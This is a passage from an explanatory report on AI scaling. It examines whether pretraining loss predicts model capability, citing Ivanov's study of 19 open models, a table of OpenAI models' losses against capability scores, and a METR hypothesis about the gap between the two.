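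Another worry is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test without an equal improvement elsewhere. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested the base models of 19 openly available systems on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. This makes the choice of a code test less worrying, although OpenAI's models may differ from those Ivanov tested.

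The change in level affects forecasts even if α never changed. A method that makes each token worth k tokens under the old method divides every data requirement by k. The estimates of 1 trillion and 13.5 trillion tokens for a loss of 1.85 both apply to the methods the Chinchilla team used in 2022, and neither fit includes a term for later improvements.

### Lower loss and greater capability

Estimating the data needed to reach a target loss also does not establish how much is needed to reach a target ability. After pretraining, developers train current models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks, and the pretraining loss does not measure what this training adds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response to Pachocki, says that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does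 not depend on this second stage.

The published examples show how far the two can diverge. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists losses beside scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

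GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated this effect in the 19 open systems by predicting each system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved, so about half of the progress in this sample came without any reduction in pretraining loss.

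Loss and capability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in that period. In 2026, the loss broke from its trend but two capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

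A small difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability, or to almost none. Even if the two Chinchilla fits agreed on how many tokens are needed to reach a loss of 1.85, developers would still have to measure what a model with that loss could do after the rest of its training.
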